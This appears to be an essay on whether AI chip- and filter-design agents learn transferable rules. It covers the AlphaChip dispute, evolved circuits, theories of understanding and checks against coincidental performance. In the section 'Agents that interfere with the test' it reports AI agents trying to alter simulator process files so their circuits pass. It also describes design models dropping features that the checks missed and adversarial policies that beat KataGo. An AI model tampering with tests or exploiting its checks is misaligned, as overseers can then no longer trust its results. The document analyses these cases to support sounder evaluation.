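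Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's public code against other methods in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the assessment had not run AlphaChip as described in *Nature*. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have since revised their paper to describe the position in November 2025, so the 2024 objection does not address the revised numbers. Both sides have a stake in the result, since Goldie and colleagues developed AlphaChip and Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, a competing program.

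**Initial placement.** The program that forms the clusters can use rough cell positions from a commercial design tool. If those positions contained most of a good layout, the agent would get credit for the tool's work. The original assessment found wires up to 10% shorter with the commercial positions than without them. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had placed all the cells at one point, which produced useless clusters, and that the agent never receives the initial positions. In their own test on a block of a Google chip, the wirelength was 5,176 with an initial placement and 5,133 without.

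The revised assessment supports them. On one design, AlphaChip's routed wires were 3% to 7% shorter without the commercial starting positions than with them. The older result used earlier code, a shorter training run and a version of the design for an older manufacturing process. The newer result rules out initial placement as the main source of the current version's score.

AlphaChip can pre-train on practice chips before it starts on the one it has to place. The original assessment left this step out, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing a Go program that has never been trained on a game of Go. Their objection is fair where claims about learned rules are concerned, because pre-training could produce a reusable rule. An agent that starts from scratch and trains on a single chip is in effect searching for one layout, and nothing in the result shows that it learned anything reusable.

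Cheng and colleagues tested the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. On a small design with 133 macros, it took about as long to reach a good layout as training from scratch, although the developers had reported that pre-training cut the time from 48 hours to 6. Pre-training helped a lot on larger designs. On a design with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained network reached a proxy cost of 0.707. On one with 266 macros, pre-training reduced the estimated wire length by 36%.

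The network evidently carried something over from the earlier chips. This may have been knowledge of placement, or only a starting point that made training more stable. Pre-training another network on chips with scrambled connections could help distinguish the two. If that made training on the large design succeed equally well, there would be little reason to attribute the benefit to placement knowledge.

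Goldie and colleagues also objected that the original assessment used too little compute, with 26 programs collecting experience instead of 512, half as many graphics processors, and training runs that stopped too early. For the revision, Cheng and colleagues used 256 programs and trained for twice as long as recommended. They kept eight graphics processors, citing advice from Google's researchers. On Google's public test chip they reached proxy costs of 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, both better than the 0.787 computed from Google's published results. Lack of compute is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results on that chip, though larger chips might still benefit from more.

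**Baselines.** The main competitor was *simulated annealing*, which moves macros at random, keeps improvements and accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. It learns nothing from one chip to the next. Cheng and colleagues ran 80 copies at once and periodically replaced the worse layouts with copies of the best eight. One of their nine comparisons, for a processor with 220 macros, gave these results:

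| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength (m) | Total timing shortfall (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | not applicable |

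(The figures count one graphics processor as ten CPUs and leave out the cost of Google's pre-training.)

Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine comparisons and shorter routed wires in seven. AlphaChip had the smaller timing shortfall in five, according to the table, though the text gives the count as six. A low proxy cost is therefore no evidence of learned placement knowledge, because a program without such knowledge can usually achieve a lower one. But annealing is a strong search method, so losing to it doesn't show that AlphaChip learned nothing. Comparing AlphaChip with random placements would test that better, but the assessment doesn't include that comparison.

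The human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost in the table and the best timing. To see how closely the two are related in general, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for another design by proxy cost and by several final measures. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, two rankings order a random pair of layouts the same way with probability (1 + τ)/2. For proxy cost and routed wirelength, τ was 0.402, which gives a probability of 70%. For total timing shortfall, it was 0.090, which gives 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

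Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this test for looking only at layouts with low proxy costs. Excluding bad layouts tends to weaken a correlation, so the proxy cost may still be useful for avoiding poor designs. Among good designs, however, the reward probably isn't the reason an AlphaChip layout has unusually good timing.

Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one design, three times with each of three seeds. The total timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, and three runs with the same seed gave 164, 228 and 355. Simulated annealing with ten different seeds ranged from 37 to 141. A team that ran each program once could have compared 60 with 141 and concluded that AlphaChip was better, although its average shortfall was 160 nanoseconds and annealing's was 94.

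Goldie and colleagues also report that three generations of Google's AI chips contain 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts, respectively. In an internal blind comparison on 20 blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Software licences prevent them from publishing the details. If these results are right, AlphaChip's layouts are good, at least on Google's chips, but the results don't show how much of that quality comes from rules the network learned and how much from the search and the programs around it.

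### Circuits that used their surroundings

Evolutionary search on physical hardware has produced stranger examples. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip whose logic cells and connections software can reconfigure. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had 100 cells but no clock to time the tones, and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, many thousands of times faster than the tones vary.

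A genetic algorithm evolved strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a configuration of the cells. The program loaded every candidate onto the real chip, applied ten bursts of tone and scored it by the difference in average output voltage. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

Thompson fixed each cell's output at a constant value in turn and found that only 32 of the cells reduced the circuit's performance when fixed. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, so he suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A logic diagram would therefore leave out part of what made the circuit work, and any rule inferred from it would be the wrong explanation.

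The circuit also depended on its position on the chip and on temperature. When Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output flickered on one of the tones at 43 °C and on the other at 23.5 °C. The loss from changing position was easy to correct, since another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson proposed scoring future candidates on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could not rely on one particular chip or set of conditions.

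In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe circuits that depended on the room they were in. The aim was to make a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals stayed steady enough to pass during each two-millisecond measurement. Anyone judging by the score alone would have thought these circuits generated a signal, when they were receiving one.

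Other circuits from the same laboratory stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had provided a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and simulated versions did not oscillate, although the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to matter.

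### Agents that interfere with the test

An agent that designs circuits in simulation may be able to raise its score by changing the simulation instead of improving the circuit. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a set of circuit design tasks that take agents hours, reports that a review of the benchmark found attempts at this. The agents can edit files and run simulations, and some tried to alter the temperature coefficients in the *process design kit*, the files that define how a factory's components behave in the simulator. With the right changes, a circuit could appear to tolerate heat that would disrupt a real one.

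The developers tightened their checks and moved the final test to a separate, protected workspace. Only the submitted circuit goes there, so changes to the agent's copy of the kit no longer affect the result.

Alpha-RF's agent can't alter any files, but its designs could still score well because of errors in its neural simulator. It therefore helps to simulate the chosen designs again with a conventional program, as Tran and colleagues did. *ZeroSim* (2025) describes a similar check in amplifier design. Its neural simulator made a reinforcement learning agent nearly 13 times faster at sizing a circuit that was not in the simulator's training data. The researchers then ran the final design through SPICE, a conventional circuit simulator, and confirmed that it met the requirements.

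Such a check only catches errors that the two simulators don't share. If both use the same altered process design kit, both will produce the same error. Fabricating the circuit avoids this, but testing only one prototype on one bench can still lead to the problems that Thompson, Bird and Layzell ran into.

### Checks for coincidental performance

A comparison with random search is only fair if both sides have the same budget, and there are two sensible ways to count it. Suppose an agent simulates T designs during training, then tries K candidates for each of M specifications. Its total cost per specification is

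K + T/M.

With invented values of T = 1,000,000, K = 100 and M = 50, that comes to 20,100 simulated designs. A random search with 20,100 designs per specification tests whether the training was worth the simulations it used, while one with 100 designs is the comparison described earlier for separating intuition from search. An agent that beats the 100-design search but loses to the 20,100-design search may have learned a real rule but used too many simulations to learn it.

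Each check in the table exposes a different cause, so an agent that passes one may still fail another.

| Check | How to do it | What it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with an equal budget | Score as many random designs as the agent tries, and keep the best | An easy task, or selection doing the work | The Alpha-RF team did not report one |
| Several seeds | Train the agent repeatedly and report the spread | A lucky run | AlphaChip's timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 ns in the tests of Cheng and colleagues |
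| Independent simulation or fabrication | Test the final designs in another simulator, or build them and vary the chip, the room and the temperature | Simulator errors, tampering, or dependence on one test bench | The score of Thompson's circuit fell by 7% on another part of the chip |
| Unlike test cases | Use designs that differ clearly from the training examples | Memorised answers | The preference-trained reward model of Chen and colleagues went from 1.00 to 0.09 |
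| Removal of supplied information | Take away starting layouts, expert examples and helper programs one at a time | Help from elsewhere | AlphaChip did about as well without an initial placement, as both Goldie and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found |

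## What it would take to say the agent understands the circuit

An agent could pass all of these checks and still not understand why its rule works. It could add resonators for the right specifications, prompted by the right state in its network, without anything like an engineer's knowledge of what a resonator does to a signal. Understanding is the strongest claim one could make about a design agent and the hardest to test, partly because people disagree about what the word means.

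### From good designs to understanding

Tran and colleagues don't say that their agent understands filters. They credit the agent with human design intuition, and the neural simulator with having learned physics. But it is a short step from there to this argument:

1. The agent's designs follow the engineers' rules.
2. Those rules reflect how filters work.
3. An agent could follow them so reliably only by grasping how filters work.
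4. So the agent grasps how filters work.

The published designs bear out the opening premise for resonator length, but only weakly for the number of resonators.

The rules reflect how filters work but leave out most of the explanation. The length rule doesn't mention that half a wavelength has to fit along each resonator, so someone who knew only the rule would not know how to adjust the length for a board that slows the wave more.

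The argument fails at its premise about reliability. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations. That list would be far too long to build, but a list of filters would be short enough to store. If each of the five numbers in a specification could take 20 values, there would be 3.2 million specifications, and a table listing ten filter dimensions for each would take up about 130 megabytes. Its designs would follow the engineers' rules as reliably as those of whoever filled it in, even though the table would understand nothing.

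Daniel Dennett describes natural cases of this kind in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The chick then gets all the food, which is a good reason to do it, but the chick doesn't need to know the reason. Natural selection favoured chicks that behaved as if they did. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. Training could do the same for Alpha-RF. The physics explains the length rule, and the reward would shape the policy to fit the rule whether or not the policy represented the reason for it.

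These examples are compatible with a weaker premise. The more an agent succeeds in situations unlike those it trained on, the less likely it is that a table or a habit explains its success. Evidence of understanding therefore has to come from unfamiliar situations, but the six published filters all came from the ranges the agent had trained on.

### What experts understand

Engineers also use rules they can't derive. In the usual process, as Tran and colleagues describe it, an engineer calculates a first design from formulas. This design often misses the specification in full-wave simulation because fields at high frequencies couple in complicated ways. When it does, the engineer adjusts it by intuition.

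Some expert habits may not be good ones. Borivoje Nikolić, a professor at Berkeley, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that people who move a design to a new manufacturing process tend to assume the old topology is still close to the best. He thinks AI may not be held back by that assumption.

"Expert-like intuition" is therefore a weaker claim than understanding, and it could be true even if Alpha-RF encodes nothing about waves. But when a rule fails, experts can usually look up the derivation, ask a colleague, or notice that a request makes no sense. Alpha-RF's policy returns ten numbers for every request, even an impossible one.

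### What the word could mean

Some philosophers treat understanding as a set of abilities that come in degrees. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills lists what someone who understands why something is true can do. They can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, find the reason when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

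Hills's account is attractive because it fits how teachers judge students and because each ability can be tested separately. Alpha-RF might have one of these abilities, since it uses more resonators when the rejection target is strict. Whether it can do the same in similar cases depends on how similar they are. It cannot give or follow an explanation, so on Hills's account it understands very little, even if it designs well.

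Block's table is a problem for this account, because a long enough table could have any ability on the list. Other philosophers therefore ask for something inside the system that produces the answers. James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation must let us say what would have happened if things had been different. A designer with a working model of a filter can say what a wider third opening would do, and why, without having seen that exact filter before.

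Alpha-RF splits design and prediction between two networks. The policy designs filters but doesn't predict how changing them would alter their response. The neural simulator can predict the effect of many such changes. For example, anyone can widen an opening in the picture of a layout and read off the new response. The complete program both proposes layouts and predicts their responses, which comes closer to a designer's model than either network alone, but it still can't explain why a layout works.

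Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) look for the internal structure directly in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

- *conceptual*, when a network has an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing;
- *state-of-the-world*, when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes;
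- *principled*, when it stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and finds a single subnetwork that produces them.

Beckmann and Queloz write about language models, but their levels of understanding also apply to an agent that designs filters. The agent would have conceptual understanding if it had a feature for the required order that worked for both narrow and wide filters. A one-step agent has little to keep track of. It would have principled understanding if one computation had replaced many local rules, which researchers could test by intervening on the activations. They also warn that networks often run several mechanisms side by side for the same task, so an agent could calculate the required order properly and still make some of its choices using a shortcut.

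A third view is that the word "understands" adds nothing once the tests are done. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and proposed replacing it with a conversational test. The history of chip design gives this view some support. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, told Tom's Hardware that every advance in design automation set off a debate about whether machines can really think. People once regarded finding short routes for wires as a distinctly human ability, but it is now undergraduate coursework.

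A list of test results is probably enough for an engineer deciding whether to use Alpha-RF next week. But when we say that a student understands filters, we expect them to cope with questions nobody has asked yet, and we need some basis for that expectation beyond a finite list of results. Even someone who would rather avoid the word "understands" has to choose which tests to run. Woodward's account helps with that choice because it recommends changing something the agent has always been able to rely on.

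### Did the simulator learn Maxwell's equations?

Tran and colleagues' boldest claim is that the neural simulator generalises to designs "far from the training dataset" and has in a sense learned Maxwell's equations. Their evidence is its accuracy on plain waveguides of several lengths, which should let nearly all the signal through at every frequency.

The team made these waveguides by setting the openings to 2.7 mm, one 0.1 mm step wider than the widest in the training layouts. That step is two pixels in the image the simulator receives.

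The combination of openings may have been more unusual. If the team drew the training widths uniformly at random and used each number of resonators equally often, about 40 of the 100,000 layouts would be two-resonator filters with all three openings at 2.5 or 2.6 mm. Almost certainly none would be a seven-resonator filter with all eight openings that wide, so a long waveguide would combine openings much like those in the training data in a way the data did not include.

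An accurate transmission strength for the waveguides is some evidence that the simulator also predicts the *phase* accurately, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave comes out. A program that reported full transmission for every layout would also get the strength right, but the simulator has to output the real and imaginary parts of the transmission, which depend on the phase. With the channel assumed earlier, 4.0 mm wide on a board with εᵣ = 3.5, the phase after 20 mm differs by about half a cycle between 30 and 33 GHz. This reverses the sign of both parts but leaves the strength unchanged. A network that predicted the phase poorly would tend to output values near zero, because that keeps its average error down, and the transmission would come out too weak.

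The test shows real generalisation, but only to cases close to the training data, because the channel width, the board and the frequencies were the same as in training. Maxwell's equations relate electric and magnetic fields at every point, in any material and any shape, whereas the simulator takes only the positions of the vias as input and outputs no fields.

The team could check some consequences of the physics on the existing simulator, without a single new full-wave simulation. A filter has no power supply, so the power it reflects and the power it transmits can't add up to more than it receives:

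|S11|² + |S21|² ≤ 1.

The network's last layer keeps each real and imaginary part between −1 and 1, but that doesn't guarantee this inequality. Another check is to reverse the order of the openings, which turns the filter around. The reflections at the two ports should then swap, and the transmission should stay the same. The team could draw a million layouts, including some well outside the training range, and count the violations. A simulator that often broke these laws would not have learned Maxwell's equations in any useful sense, but obeying them wouldn't show that it had, because they also hold for other kinds of waves.

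### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately enough to predict their positions, decades before Newton explained the orbits with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions very accurately. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

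F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting this force, with only a small number of examples. If the network had been using something like the force to predict the orbits, it should have needed few examples to get the rest right.

The network's predictions of the force were poor. The team also used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the network was applying. This produced a complicated formula unlike Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a reference model that had access to the true state of each system.

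The network may still have represented forces in a form that a little extra training could not bring out, just as a linear probe can miss a quantity that is there. But a network that only has to predict positions doesn't need forces, since Kepler's laws predict planetary positions without them. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't establish knowledge of the law, although the Maxwell claim assumes it does.

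The same test would suit Alpha-RF's simulator. The team could have the full-wave solver save the electric field strength at the center of each resonator, then train the neural simulator further on these values for perhaps 100 layouts and test it on several thousand others. For comparison, they would repeat this with the same layouts on an untrained copy of the network and on one that had learned only to read the dimensions off the picture. If the simulator did much better than both, its internal features would contain something about the fields. If it did no better than the network that reads dimensions, it would probably have learned to map dimensions directly to responses.

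### A different circuit board

Changing the board's insulating material would test both networks. A higher permittivity (εᵣ in the resonator formula) lowers the resonant frequency of a resonator of a given length, so the designer has to shorten the resonator to restore the requested frequency.

Physics determines how much the length must change. The table gives the length that puts the resonance at 33 GHz in a channel 4.0 mm wide. The last column shows a shortcut that scales the length for the εᵣ = 3.5 board by 1/√εᵣ, which would work only if the channel width could shrink too.

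| Permittivity | Length from the box formula (mm) | Length from the shortcut (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.47 | 3.30 |
| 3.5 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 4.0 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| 4.5 | 2.54 | 2.69 |
| 5.0 | 2.36 | 2.56 |

All of these lengths are within the range Alpha-RF can use. The openings would shift the exact values, so the team would take the reference lengths from full-wave simulations.

This test would be unfair on Alpha-RF as it stands, because neither network's input includes the board's material, so the same picture would have different correct answers on different boards. The team would have to add the permittivity to both inputs and retrain both networks, for example on boards with permittivities of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and then test them on boards with permittivities of 4.5 and 5.0.

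If the agent kept the length at about 3.06 mm on the 5.0 board, it would have ignored the material. A length near 2.56 mm would suggest the shortcut, and one near 2.36 mm would suggest that it had learned how width and length combine. However, a smooth curve through the three training boards might also end up close to 2.36 mm. Failure would be less informative, because networks often go wrong outside their training range for many reasons. The team should therefore repeat the test with a narrower channel, which also changes the length in a known way.

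Someone who knows Maxwell's equations could use the present simulator for a new board just by relabelling the frequencies. If losses are negligible and the same material fills the whole channel, a filter on a board with a dielectric constant of 4.0 responds at 33 GHz as the same filter on a 3.5 board responds at 33 × √(4.0/3.5), or about 35.3 GHz. That relation follows from the equations in a few lines, and nothing in the waveguide test suggests that the network contains it.

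### Superhuman play with a gap

Programs that play the board game Go show that an agent can perform very well with much less understanding than its performance suggests. KataGo, a program trained mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

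The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. In its most successful attack, it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones. It then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. The same method worked on other strong programs, and human experts could also learn it and win without a computer's help.

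A player who understands capture should understand it for rings too. On the graded view, KataGo understands a great deal of Go and lacks one piece. On Woodward's view, the gap is more telling because it suggests that KataGo judges whether a group is safe by something that usually accompanies safety but doesn't for rings.

In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring, so the defended programs had learned to handle the examples they saw but not the danger of the ring in general.

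Random test games would hardly ever have exposed this, because ordinary opponents don't build such positions. Random specifications could miss a gap in a filter agent in the same way. A team could search for one using the 100,000 layouts in Alpha-RF's training set, since each has a known response that the team can turn into a specification. If that specification falls within the agent's training ranges, a low reward is the agent's failure, because at least one filter meets the specification exactly. If the failures clustered, say among wide filters with uneven rejection on the two sides, the team would have found a weakness comparable to the ring.

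### Checking designs that nobody has to understand

Chip companies can use a design without settling whether the agent understands the circuit. OpenAI has used its language models on Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, since early 2025. The models propose changes to the code that describes the chip's logic. The team estimates that these changes cut the area of the logic cells by about 13% in one unit and 10% in another. In one multiplier, a redesign saved about 15% of the area and reduced the time from two clock cycles to one. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the savings apply to individual blocks, not the whole chip.

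OpenAI also worked on AMD's processors, where the model used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip design software, to check that each rewrite preserved a block's behaviour. OpenAI doesn't describe the method, but a common one gives the old and new versions the same inputs and has a solver look for any input that makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the new version is as correct as the old one, regardless of who or what wrote it. Testing every input instead would be impractical, because two 32-bit numbers can be combined in 2⁶⁴ ways, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second.

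OpenAI goes further and says it has seen the model "reason about RTL at the level of an expert microarchitect" (RTL is the code that describes the logic). The improvements are good evidence of skill, but concluding from them that the model reasons like an expert again infers understanding from performance. Researchers can ask a language model, unlike Alpha-RF, why a change works and when it would stop working. They could then test its answers against simulations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

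The people involved seem to have understood most of the changes. OpenAI's account describes none that its engineers could not explain. Greg Brockman, the company's president, says in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* that human designers could have come up with all of them. He says experts who looked at a change afterwards would say it was on their list, but about 20 items down. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, stresses in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that talented engineers guided the models throughout.

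Verification would also have worked for a change that nobody could explain, but it only shows that a design meets the requirements it was checked against. OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested five models on two small open-source processors. The models either improved an existing design or wrote a new one from written requirements, and the score was the estimated number of instructions per second. A design scored zero if it failed a check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. All five models did better when they started from the requirements. This may be partly because they could leave out features of the original processors that the checks didn't cover, such as performance counters and some instructions. OpenAI suggests requiring those features and setting a tighter limit on area.

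An engineer who knew what the counters were for would have asked about them without needing a check to prompt the question. That knowledge also matters when a block has to change later. Suppose a smaller adder works only because two of its inputs never arrive in the same cycle. It passes every check on this chip, but it can fail on the next one if a different block feeds it and nobody wrote the condition down.

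Verification provides less assurance for filters. A new filter has no old version to compare it with, so the team simulates the layout as drawn and checks it against five targets. With the board assumed above, a fabrication error that made the resonators of a 33 GHz filter 0.05 mm too long would lower its centre frequency by about 0.33 GHz. That is 1% of the centre frequency but half the width of a 2% band. Simulating the drawn layout would not reveal this problem, and Alpha-RF's reward does not train the agent to avoid it.
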